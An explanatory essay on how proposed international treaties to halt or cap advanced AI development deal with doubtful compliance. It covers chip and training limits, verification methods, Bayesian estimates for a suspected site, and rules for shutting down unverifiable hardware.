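# How AI halt and treaty plans respond to unresolved compliance doubts

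## The plans and the kinds of doubt they must handle

Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have drafted several plans for states to stop, limit or jointly control the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They mainly fear artificial superintelligence, meaning AI so much better than humans at every kind of mental work that people could not stop it if its aims went wrong. The plans are modelled on arms control. Each state accepts limits on what it may build, and in return it gets some way to check that the others keep to the same limits.

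Checks do not always establish whether a state is complying with an agreement. Satellite pictures may show a large building with a heavy power supply but not the machines inside it, and a state may turn inspectors away for reasons unrelated to AI. Such cases can leave a *compliance doubt*, a suspicion of a breach that the available evidence neither confirms nor dispels. Other states may punish or even attack a country that kept its word if they act on a false suspicion, but a banned project may run to completion if they ignore a true one. A plan therefore needs rules for uncertain cases as well as clear ones, and the published plans differ in how fully they provide them.

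No treaty of this kind exists. The first legally binding international treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in September 2024, concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law (JURIST, *Council of Europe opens world's first global AI treaty for signature*, 2024). In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the AI industry to coordinate the pace of its progress, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Later that month, Axios reported, the United States announced a dialogue with China on advanced AI, with the next exchange due by November.

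### Three families of plan

A *halt* stops advances in AI capability. The most detailed example is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It contains fifteen draft articles for a coalition that the United States and China would lead. Under this draft (the "MIRI agreement"), people could keep using existing AI models, but states would prevent anyone from making more capable ones, possibly for decades. The argument for stopping early is that nobody yet knows how to make a very capable system reliably share human aims, and nobody can tell before training what a new system will be able to do. The limit therefore has to be set well below the level of capability that would be dangerous.

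Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement is missing. MIRI's *Summary*, an informal digest of the draft, outlines a gradual route instead. States would first track chips at home and share a little information, then set up secure channels and warn each other of large training runs. They would negotiate limits and jointly test the verification methods only after that.

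*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (the "book draft") appeared online in September 2025 as a companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It is closely related to the MIRI agreement and sets the same limits on training and chips. Its institutions are more like those of the United Nations, with a new International Superintelligence Agency and a governing council of 15 states.

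A *compute cap* limits how much computation developers may use to train an AI system, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes a ban on AI systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Developers of systems between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits and risk assessments.

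The two families overlap. The 2023 compute-cap treaty also bans human-level AI and superintelligence outright, and the MIRI agreement relies on a compute cap to enforce its halt. They differ on whether to restrict research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, so a fixed cap would gradually become less effective at limiting capability. Miotti proposes that states review the threshold at a yearly conference. The MIRI agreement would also restrict the research that makes training cheaper, which is much more intrusive and harder to check.

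The third family places advanced AI development under an *international authority*. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), a single project exempt from a moratorium on AI development above a compute limit. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at roughly human level across all tasks. One can object that the exemption defeats the purpose of the limit. If nobody knows how to build such a system safely, it matters little who runs the project. And if the limit is so low that crossing it is harmless, states will want to cross it for their own purposes.

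Each family needs verification, for somewhat different reasons. A halt fails if one secret project succeeds anywhere, so its members need assurance about everybody, including states that never joined. Voluntary declarations will not provide that assurance, since Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips. A cap adds a measurement problem, because nobody outside a building can count the operations its computers perform. Miotti starts from self-reporting by states but requires a procedure that can also expose undeclared facilities. Members of a common project would have to check that no outsider is building a rival and that the project itself stays within its mandate.

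The debate includes other plans. Some of the principles in Miotti's text come from the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, a 2023 blueprint. The campaign group ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews such proposals and makes recommendations for a conditional AI safety treaty. A plan for a "hardwired pause" followed in October 2026.

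### Limits on training and on chips

The MIRI agreement, proposed by Scher and colleagues, would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. The ban would have covered DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025 and took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A developer who wants to train with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to report the run in advance, get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, and accept monitoring. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would have no oversight. Models that existed before the agreement would have a tighter limit of 10^23 FLOP of further training, because many of them are already public and nobody can recall them.

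Since states cannot observe each other's FLOP directly, the draft also limits hardware. It measures computing capacity in *H100-equivalents*. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip, or 990 trillion FLOP a second. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, must be in a facility that the state has declared to the *technical body*, the staff that monitors compliance. States have 120 days to find and declare these clusters, and must update the register at least every 90 days after that.

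The figure of 16 chips follows from the training limits. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips use an 8-bit number format and run at half their peak rate. An H100 is twice as fast in this format, so the two factors cancel, and 16 chips perform about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP a second. Someone with a small undeclared cluster of this size could therefore pass the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days, but would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the level at which training is banned.

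The table compares three drafts that set out the duties of states article by article.

| Plan | Authors and date | What is limited | Who monitors | Is there a rule for inconclusive monitoring? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement | Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | Training above 10^24 FLOP; undeclared clusters above 16 H100-equivalents; some AI research | The United States and China through their own agencies, with a Coalition Technical Body | Yes for declared chips: power them off. None for a failed inspection of a suspected site |
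| Book draft | Companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, September 2025 | Same training and chip limits; a broader list of AI research | International Superintelligence Agency, with intelligence from member states | Same as the MIRI agreement |
| 2023 compute-cap treaty | Miotti with Wasil, 2023 | AI systems above 10^24 FLOP; human-level AI and superintelligence | States, by self-reporting; an agency still to be negotiated | No |

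The power-off rule is the only firm instruction for handling doubt in the three plans. If the technical body cannot get enough assurance that AI hardware is free of banned work, the hardware must be turned off, and inspectors or other approved means must confirm that it stays off. The rule is in the article on declared facilities, where monitors already know what is in the building. The MIRI agreement and the book draft provide for inspections of undeclared sites, but neither has a clause for inspectors who are refused entry or leave unsure. Miotti's plan would require states to report suspected developers of highly dangerous AI to the UN Security Council and to investigate credible threats, but it has no provision for an investigation that ends without a finding.

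### A suspected site

Suppose state A uses satellites to find a closed military site in state B that draws about 14 megawatts of electricity. An H100 uses 700 watts, so 10,000 of them use 7 megawatts, and servers and cooling roughly double that. The site could therefore hold about 10,000 H100-equivalents, 625 times the size at which the MIRI agreement requires a declaration. B replies that it does no AI work there.

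The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Fourteen megawatts can also power radar, ordinary servers or a factory. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors may have to visit aluminium smelters to check that nobody has turned them into data centres. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so B could also use them to run a larger cluster on the same power. The estimated cluster is close to the smallest size that the MIRI team thinks intelligence services could probably locate without the host state's help, which is about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

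If A's suspicion is right, the stakes are high. On the assumptions above, ten thousand H100-equivalents perform about 10^19 FLOP a second and would finish a 10^24 FLOP run in roughly 1.2 days. At the 2025 price, the chips would cost a little over $300 million, which many defence ministries could afford.

### Four ways to remain unsure

B may refuse to let anyone in. Refusal alone proves little, because a military site holds secrets worth guarding whatever its computers are used for. Scher and colleagues accept this for declared sites. They expect armed forces and intelligence agencies to resist monitoring of computers that have nothing to do with AI, and at sensitive facilities they would allow more automated checks and less physical access for foreigners. However, once the *Executive Council*, the governing body in both MIRI-related drafts, has called for a *challenge inspection*, a short-notice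 visit to a suspected site, B must grant access, and refusing is itself a violation. A can then point to a definite violation, but still has no new information about what is in the building or whether B committed the violation A first suspected.

Now suppose that B opens the gate and the inspectors find racks of AI chips. B should have declared them, but the inspectors still don't know what B did with them, and the right response may depend heavily on that. The same chips can train a new model or run a finished one, and running a finished model is called inference. The MIRI agreement permits inference at monitored facilities and bans large training runs everywhere. In a talk titled *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher acknowledged that it is difficult to tell benign AI activity from dangerous activity. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster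 connections between chips than inference does, so slow cabling would count in B's favour. Fast cabling would be only weak evidence against B, because a facility may have it without using it for training. A change in training methods could also make cabling worthless as a clue. In this case, the inspectors have seen the evidence, but it is consistent with both training and inference.

Doubt can also survive a clean result. The inspectors may see one hall out of several, find ordinary servers and go home. How far this should reassure A depends on the chance that they would have found a cluster if there was one. Say that A starts with a 30 percent suspicion, and that the visit had a 40 percent chance of exposing a real cluster. A clean result then lowers the suspicion only to about 20 percent. Had the visit been thorough enough to expose a real cluster 95 times in 100, the same result would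 lower it to about 2 percent. (The percentages are invented, but the arithmetic is general.)

Paper records have the same weakness. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have already been smuggled into China. That stock could fill the suspected site at least ten times over, so a sales ledger with no gaps rules out little. Monitoring would also take time to reach smaller clusters. Under their timetable, monitors would cover clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest over two years. In the early months, monitors will often have found nothing because they have not yet looked.

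The remaining kind of doubt is about what the rule forbids, which A and B may dispute even if they agree on every fact about the site. B's defence is that it does no AI work. The MIRI agreement's definition of AI covers any computational system that performs tasks requiring "cognition, planning, learning", which Scher and colleagues admit is possibly too broad. B's missile-tracking software might well fall under it, but whether it does hardly matters for the duty to declare. The drafters found no sharp line between AI chips and other advanced chips, so they made capacity the test. Hardware that could be configured for AI and exceeds the limit needs monitoring whatever it is running, so B could be in breach even if it does no AI work.

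B would have more room to argue under Miotti's treaty, which requires states to report "large concentrations" of advanced hardware but doesn't define the phrase. B could maintain that its site is not large.

Research rules are the most open to disagreement. The MIRI agreement restricts work that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence), and two honest experts could classify the same experiment differently. The book draft has a blunter rule. It restricts any improvement to the methods behind leading models that would make them more capable or cheaper to develop and run, along with all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. That leaves fewer borderline cases but restricts more harmless work. Both drafts assign the interpretation of these terms to a research division within the technical body, which is sensible because another site visit would not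 settle what the terms mean.

Under both drafts, any AI development that exceeds the training limits without authorisation counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its makers intended. A would not have to prove B's motive, but it would still have to prove that the training run took place.

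## What monitoring settles and what it leaves open

To rely on a limit on AI, a state has to know whether another state's declared chips are being used as reported and whether that state has undeclared chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) borrows this division from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that a country's nuclear declarations are correct and complete. Monitoring a halt on the MIRI model would also have to cover scientists' work, because members promise to keep their scientists away from certain research.

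Good monitoring of one target does not make up for poor monitoring of another. A government that wants to cheat will choose the route where detection is least likely, so Baker and colleagues estimate that a regime is roughly as likely to detect a violation as its weakest part is. They allow for exceptions because the least-watched route may be expensive and a cheat could combine small violations on several routes. Still, if state B has a secret project, it is probably running it somewhere inspectors don't monitor.

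### Declared chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting. The operator of a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did and when. Monitors check the register, partly by rerunning samples of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. If the register passes these checks, the operator can argue that the declared work leaves too few chip-hours for a banned training run.

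The margin for error is small. Under the MIRI drafters' assumptions, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 280,000 chip-hours on H100s. A declared centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so if 4 percent of those hours were unexplained, they would be enough for a banned run. At a centre ten times the size, 0.4 percent would be enough.

Baker and colleagues designed their methods to detect much larger violations, involving thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Five thousand H100s running for three months would perform nearly 4 × 10^25 FLOP, almost forty times the MIRI limit. Baker and colleagues warn that methods based on random sampling and approximation may not reliably distinguish small violations from statistical noise. Their fairly hopeful conclusion that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI therefore may not apply to a treaty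 that bans runs at 10^24 FLOP.

A sample can come out differently when it is rerun even if the operator was honest. Computers round off as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Some models also send a question to different parts of their network depending on which other questions are in the same batch. Baker and colleagues think that operators can remove this variation by recording the random numbers they used, rerunning whole batches of work and calculating in whole numbers. Hardware faults would remain, but the studies they cite found at most about thirty memory errors per billion hours of a device's operation. After these precautions, a mismatch that returns on every attempt is strong evidence of a false declaration, though it does not show what the chips actually did.

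Monitors also need their own estimate of the chips' total work, or an operator could leave a job off the register. Power meters can help with this estimate without exposing any code, but Scher and Thiergart expect the readings to be a poor guide to the kind of work in progress if a state is trying to disguise it. They are more hopeful about a physical restriction, in which engineers would wire the chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and links to the outside that are too slow for training. An inspector would then mainly have to check the wiring, as long as training still needs fast connections.

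More exact methods use security features inside the chips, or sealed devices beside them. Features inside a chip could give the most complete record of its work, but the monitors may not trust the chip's supplier. Scher and colleagues adopt an estimate that chip features able to stand up to a competent state would take two to five years to develop, with weaker versions available in months. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around both the features and the devices until research makes substantial progress.

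AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary, proposes that the United States and China give auditors comprehensive access to major AI companies instead of waiting for futuristic technology. Scher and Thiergart also think that physical access can often replace unbuilt technology. This seems right for chips in a known building, but auditors inside the leading companies would not see a closed military site that none of those companies owns.

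Even perfect accounts would leave doubt about whether declared chips are running existing models for dangerous work, such as research towards superintelligence. Monitors can much more easily establish that nobody is training a new model. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter. They also expected monitoring to become harder if models improved before an agreement took effect, so a clean register would give less assurance if the agreement started later.

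### Undeclared clusters

Scher and Thiergart would start the search for hidden chips at the factories that make them. Secret data centres are hard to find, and several sites can train one model together, so a search for one large building could miss a secret training project. Chip production is much more concentrated. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors used in AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest features.

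If monitors know how many chips left the factories and how many are in declared buildings, they can work out how many are missing, but not where those chips are or whether they are switched on. A balanced count gives reassurance about chips made since monitoring began, but much less about older chips, some of which smugglers have already moved. Chips could also report their own location, for example by measuring how long signals take to reach servers around the world. This depends on a secret key inside each chip, and someone who extracted the key could fake the location.

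Scher and colleagues rate how useful each channel would be to foreign monitors searching for clusters of different sizes, measured in H100-equivalents. The ratings are judgements rather than measurements. A dash means they do not rely on the channel to find clusters of that size.

| Channel | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and aircraft | High | High | Some | – | – |
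| Electricity monitoring | High | High | – | – | – |
| Supply-chain records | High | High | High | High | High |
| Black-market monitoring | – | High | High | High | High |
| Site inspections | High | High | High | High | Some |
| Whistleblowers | High | High | High | High | High |
| Interviews and human intelligence | Some | Some | Some | Some | Some |
| Location tracking by firmware | – | – | – | Some | Some |

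Remote sensing becomes much less useful below 10,000 chips. At the rate assumed for B's site, a cluster of 1,000 chips draws about 1.4 megawatts, a load that many factories exceed. At that size, foreign monitors depend mainly on records, informants and visits. Inspections keep a high rating down to 100 chips, but monitors can only use them to follow up a suspicion raised by other means. The high rating for supply-chain records at every size is also hard to reconcile with the drafters' estimate of chip smuggling into China.

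Baker and colleagues are more cautious about informants. They consider whistleblower programmes and interviews the methods closest to ready, because neither needs new technology, but say it is unclear how well either would work. A whistleblower programme works only if someone who knows about a violation is willing to report it, and interviews fail if the people involved can lie convincingly.

### How far the evidence should move suspicion

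Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows what state A could reasonably conclude about B's suspected site. All the inputs below are invented and replace the percentages used earlier for the site.

Suppose A has a list of 1,000 sites broadly like B's and believes, before looking at their power supply, that 10 percent of them hold an undeclared cluster. That is 100 violating sites and 900 innocent ones. A suspicious power signal appears at 80 percent of the violating sites and 10 percent of the innocent ones, so 80 violating sites and 90 innocent sites have it. B's site has the signal, so A's suspicion should rise to 80 in 170, or 47 percent. Without the signal, it would have fallen to 20 in 830, or about 2 percent.

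Inspectors then visit B's site and find nothing. Such a visit exposes 60 percent of real clusters and never mistakes an innocent site for a violating one. Inspectors would therefore find nothing at 32 of the 80 violating sites and at all 90 innocent ones, so the suspicion about B's site falls only to 32 in 122, or 26 percent. If visits exposed 90 percent of real clusters, they would miss only 8 violating sites, and the suspicion would fall to 8 in 98, or 8 percent.

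The same calculation is shorter in odds. The starting odds of a violation are 1 to 9. Each piece of evidence multiplies them by its probability if there is a violation, divided by its probability if there is none:

(1/9) × (0.8/0.1) × (0.4/1) ≈ 0.36

Odds of 0.36 to 1 correspond to a probability of 26 percent. A's inspection found nothing, yet A is still more suspicious than it was before it looked at the power supply. Even the better inspection only brings A's suspicion slightly below where it started. A suspicion of 26 percent is hard to ignore, but it looks like a weak basis for using force.

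A second visit of the same quality would lower the 26 percent to about 12 percent, but only if its chance of success did not depend on the first visit. If the inspectors missed a cluster because B kept one hall closed, another tour of the open halls would add almost no information. The first step needs the same caution, because a government that has disguised its power supply has probably also prepared for visitors.

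The result also depends heavily on A's initial suspicion. After the same signal and the weaker inspection, a government that began at 1 percent would finish at 3 percent, and one that began at 30 percent would finish at 58 percent. These two governments could agree on every fact about the site and on the reliability of every instrument and still disagree about B.

Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and for red-team exercises, in which one group tries to defeat the monitoring. Such exercises could provide a rough catch rate for inspections, but the initial 10 percent would still depend on A's judgment of B's intentions. Exercises at innocent sites could help estimate how often false alarms occur. In the example, 90 of the 170 power signals are false alarms, and that proportion could strain cooperation if such alarms kept recurring.

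### Banned research

Research on algorithms is much less visible than a data centre. A new training method can fit in a short file, and a small team can work on it in an ordinary office. Under the MIRI agreement, monitors would therefore mainly watch people. They could interview researchers who used to work on restricted topics, track where they work now, and place auditors in selected high-risk organisations.

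How practical it is to track people with AI expertise depends on how many need to be tracked. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and report a common belief that only some hundreds are critical to the most advanced models. Tracking a group of that size may be feasible. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and perhaps tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

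Evidence from watching people is usually weak. A prominent researcher who leaves a university for a job that nobody will describe may have joined a secret project, but may also have taken an ordinary confidential job, such as one at a bank. Stronger evidence could come from training runs that are permitted but monitored under the agreement. Inspectors would check that these runs use only approved methods, and an unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had done restricted research. A state could avoid detection by keeping the new method out of its declared runs.

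If monitoring finds nothing, that is some evidence that no large project exists, but very little evidence that no small one does. Scher and colleagues think a determined intelligence community would probably notice a project with many researchers and AI chips. They concede that a smaller effort, such as work on an alternative approach to machine intelligence, might need only a few researchers and commonly available hardware.

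Whistleblowing is also less reliable in small groups. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each member of a secret team has an independent 5 percent chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report from a team of n people is 1 − 0.95^n, which is about 99 percent for a team of 100 and 23 percent for a team of five. The chance for the smaller team could be much lower in practice, because a government that needs only five people can choose them for their loyalty.

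Missed research also makes hidden chips harder to find. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold each year, monitors must be able to find clusters that shrink at the same rate. If they had to find clusters of 10,000 chips at first, they would have to find clusters of about 3,300 after one year, 1,100 after two and 370 after three. At 370 chips, electricity monitoring is no longer useful and satellites help little. In just under six years, the size would drop below the MIRI agreement's declaration threshold of 16 chips.

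The rate strongly affects how small a cluster monitors must find. After three years, they would have to find clusters of 1,250 chips if the necessary computation halved each year, and clusters of 80 if it fell fivefold each year. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. A secret advance of that size would immediately cut the number of chips needed from 10,000 to about 1,400, perhaps with no warning to the monitors.

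The threefold rate comes from a period when thousands of people worked on these methods and often published their results. Progress should be slower under a research ban, though nobody knows by how much. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body would test models from the permitted runs so that it could notice progress and lower the thresholds. These tests would not reveal improvements that a state used only in secret. Progress would be closer to the full rate under the 2023 compute-cap treaty, which doesn't restrict research on more efficient training.

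Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could indefinitely prevent violations that use a fixed amount of computation. They think monitors should watch the most advanced systems while governments prepare defences against the capabilities that will eventually spread. If governments needed more time, they could restrict chip production and perhaps large algorithmic experiments. Scher and colleagues think defences would fail against at least some of the dangers and want a halt that could last decades. They therefore need a research ban that works for just as long, and that ban would be the hardest part of their agreement to monitor.

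### Assurance and secrecy

More access would reduce many of these doubts, but even compliant states have reasons to refuse it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that the central problem is that monitoring must reveal enough for the monitoring state to trust the agreement, but not so much that the other state becomes easier to attack or coerce. Inspectors who check a military base for banned weapons may also learn how to strike it. If no level of access meets both requirements, the states will not reach an agreement, even one that would leave both better off.

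Coe and Vaynman set this out in a model in which one state may secretly arm and the other may monitor it. If the first state stays closed to inspectors, a deal can hold only when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

λ is the chance that one period of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the other state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two states gain by avoiding an arms race or war, G is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapons than under punishment, k is the cost of the attempt, and δ is the weight that states give to the next period. The left side is the reward that a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is the temptation to cheat. Inspections help the deal by raising the chance of detection, but they can also improve the inspecting state's prospects in a war and so tempt it to break the deal itself.

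The formula implies that detection matters less when cheating is fast. If λ is close to 1, the term containing τ almost disappears, because the attempt succeeds before anyone can respond. Coe and Vaynman assume that λ is small, which suits weapons programmes that take years. The cluster suspected at B's site could finish a banned training run in about 1.2 days. One such run would be far from producing a superintelligence, but A would have very little time to respond after detecting it.

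Their model also assumes that the monitoring state can miss a violation but never mistakes compliance for one. AI monitoring is likely to produce such false alarms. In the Bayes example, more than half of the power signals come from innocent sites. If the model included false alarms, more sensitive monitoring would not always help a deal, because it could also lead to the punishment of states that had complied.

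The historical evidence fits the basic argument well. By Coe and Vaynman's account, Iraq had nothing to hide after the Gulf War but obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what the inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never gave enough reassurance, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept arms limits without inspections. The most successful agreement of that period covered only large warships, which states could count through espionage.

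An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence and foreign policy, applies the problem to AI. A missile silo is easy to recognise and has one purpose, while a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A large cluster of AI chips falls between the two because it is visible but may serve banned training, commercial products and military intelligence in the same month. To find out how much training had taken place, a monitor might ask about chip numbers, connections and network traffic. The monitor could also learn from the answers how quickly a country could mobilise its computers in a crisis.

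The article's main claim is that improving one part of AI verification can worsen another. Better data analysis software makes a hidden training run easier to detect, but it also lets a rival learn more from records that once seemed harmless. A long series of bare compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and states could store the reports and study them years later with better tools. If states disclose less to prevent this, more doubt remains, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use it to demand further disclosure. The article does not estimate the size of this risk, so it does not show that better monitoring would do more harm than good.

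War on the Rocks draws a comparison with the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political decisions about how much uncertainty to accept, not the results of a technical calculation, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests. States could likewise leave AI research out of a halt if they cannot check it, but that halt would face the problem of shrinking clusters described above.

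Privacy-preserving verification is meant to provide assurance without giving up secrecy. One version uses Confidential Computing, a security feature of chips. The operator supplies its model and data, and the monitors supply their tests, all in encrypted form. On the chip, only a program that both sides have examined in advance can access these inputs. The chip runs the program and signs the result, which can be as short as a yes or no. Another version, which Baker and colleagues also describe, uses a small computing cluster whose security both sides can confirm. The cluster takes in large amounts of data and outputs only a brief verdict.

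The UK AI Security Institute has used Confidential Computing to run confidential safety evaluations in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions of Confidential Computing. The pilot shows that the procedure can work between willing partners, but it is only a limited test of whether the procedure would withstand a hostile government trying to steal a model or fake a result.

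Short verdicts address part of the objection in War on the Rocks. One yes-or-no answer a day adds up to 365 bits a year, far too little to steal a large model, which might take terabytes to copy. The pattern of answers could still reveal something about an operator's activities, and monitors will want more detail if the answers are unclear. Baker and colleagues suggest that tests could then release more information, and that people could inspect the declared material directly if this was not enough. They acknowledge that a few kilobytes could be enough to leak an algorithm. Privacy is therefore weakest in the cases where monitoring leaves doubts about compliance.

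All these techniques work only if the operator connects its machines to the system. At a site where B denies having AI chips, A must still rely on satellites, informants and a visit, and the visit could expose military secrets unrelated to AI.

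## Shutting down or restricting chips that cannot be verified

Monitoring will sometimes fail to show what the chips in a declared facility are doing. In that case, Article VII of both the MIRI agreement and the book draft requires the owner to turn off any hardware that the technical body cannot clear with "sufficient assurance", and requires monitors to continually confirm that it stays off.

Shutting down or restricting chips that cannot be verified puts the burden of proof on their owner. Nobody has to show that the owner broke a limit, or even that a breach is likely. An owner who has done nothing wrong could lose the use of its chips because a monitoring method stopped working. Suppose inspectors have cleared fifty data centres because their cables are too slow for training, and researchers then find a way to train over slow cables. All fifty would have to shut down, although nothing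 inside them had changed, until inspectors had another way to clear them.

There is a good case for this arrangement. The owner knows what its chips have been doing and can usually prove it more easily than an outsider can. The threat of a shutdown gives the owner a reason to keep full records and let inspectors in. Inspectors would find it much easier to check that chips are off than to check what they are doing. A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 14 megawatts at full load, including its servers and cooling, and next to nothing when it is off, so a power meter should show if the owner secretly turns it back on. The owner also could not easily report idle chips as scrap and send them to another site, because both drafts count broken chips as working until the technical body certifies their destruction.

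### The cost of a false alarm

The owner bears the cost of a shutdown or restriction even if the doubt turns out to be unfounded. Neither version of Article VII offers compensation, sets a time limit or defines how much assurance is enough. At the 2025 price, 10,000 H100s cost about $310 million, and Scher and colleagues put the working life of AI chips at a few years. If it is four years, the chips lose about $6.5 million in value each month, whether or not they run. Any lost business would add to that loss.

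Some shutdowns could last for years. Scher and colleagues think current chips probably have security flaws that would let owners evade remote monitoring. Until chip security improves, they expect chips to need either continuous on-site monitoring or a shutdown. They also adopt the estimate that secure on-chip mechanisms will take two to five years, so an owner who could not accept inspectors might lose the use of the chips for most of their working life.

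Honest owners could easily outnumber cheats among those who have to shut down. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 declared clusters are doing banned work, and monitors fail to clear 18 of those 20 and 5 percent of the other 980. Of the 67 clusters that would have to shut down, 49, or nearly three-quarters, would belong to honest owners.

Whether that is a reasonable price depends on what a missed violation would cost. Let p be the probability that a cluster is doing banned work, C the cost of idling an honest cluster, and L the loss from leaving a cheating one running. A shutdown has the lower expected cost when

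pL > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p > C/(C + L)

If L is 99 times C, monitors should shut down any cluster with more than a 1 percent chance of being used to cheat. If a government takes L to be human extinction, the threshold is so close to zero that hardly any cluster could pass. A single run slightly above 10^24 FLOP would probably be harmless in itself, and a government that based L on that run alone would accept much more doubt. The two governments would disagree about what counts as "sufficient" because they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

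A shutdown is a far better response to weak evidence than sanctions or an attack, because the owner can turn the chips back on later. But a shutdown rule gives owners a reason not to declare their chips, since it affects only the clusters that monitors know about.

The founding members of the MIRI agreement might avoid the rule altogether. The United States and China can each veto the technical body's decisions, apparently including an order to turn off American or Chinese chips. Other members would have no veto. In the book draft, the Executive Council oversees the agency and decides by majority, so no single state could block a shutdown.

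### Partial restrictions and remote switches

A shutdown is the most drastic option in Article VII. Both drafts also let the technical body restrict how chips operate, which could give enough assurance to keep them running. The body could limit how quickly chips exchange data, how fast they calculate, or which number formats they use.

Limits on data exchange work only while training needs faster connections than inference does, and that may not last. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on computers on different continents, connected by ordinary internet. As a rule of thumb, training such a model on a trillion fragments of text takes about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is above the MIRI agreement's threshold for approval but well below its threshold for a ban. The same review found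 no quantitative analysis of which bandwidth limit would stop frontier training while still permitting legitimate high-performance computing. Both drafts also restrict research on distributed training, and the hardware limit depends on that restriction, which is much harder to monitor.

A speed limit would give monitors more time. At 1 percent of full speed, 10,000 H100s would need nearly four months for a training run of 10^24 FLOP, instead of 1.2 days. Permitted work would slow too, though perhaps by less, because the speed of running a finished model often depends more on how fast a chip reads its memory than on how fast it calculates.

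Limits on number formats would help separate AI from other computing. AI programs usually tolerate imprecise numbers, while many scientific simulations need precise ones. A chip that was fast only in precise formats would still be useful for weather forecasting but would be inefficient for AI. This could suit a government laboratory that says it has no AI programme, but it would not help a company that runs a permitted chatbot.

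Unlike the book draft, the MIRI agreement includes remote deactivation, which would let the Executive Council disable chips "if compliance cannot be verified". *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes one way to build an off-switch into a chip. The chip produces a random number, and an outside authority signs it with a secret key. The chip checks the signature using a public key built into its circuits and keeps running only if the signature is valid. It needs a new signature, or licence, at regular intervals, and the number changes each time so that the owner cannot reuse an old licence. One calculation in the paper assumes two licences a day for each section of a chip. At that rate, a chip would stop within about half a day after the authority stopped signing.

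With this design, chips stop unless somebody acts. Under the MIRI agreement, chips seem to keep running unless the Council decides to disable them, and its proactive decisions need consensus. The United States or China could therefore refuse to let its own chips be disabled. If both countries had to sign every licence, either could stop all the licensed chips in the world by refusing to sign. The draft leaves this choice open. The same hardware could also be used as a mutual kill switch against a state that withdrew from the agreement.

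Licensing could even shut down hidden chips, since the authority could refuse to sign a licence for any chip it could not account for. But the chips would need the switch built in, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that new hardware takes years to design and even longer to replace what people already own. Scher and colleagues warn that owners of existing chips could decline to install new firmware, the software built into a chip. If state B has H100s at the site state A suspects, they would therefore keep running.

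### Factories and stockpiles

Both drafts apply a similar default to chip factories. If monitoring a factory is not feasible or not yet in place, the factory must stop making AI chips until the technical body is satisfied.

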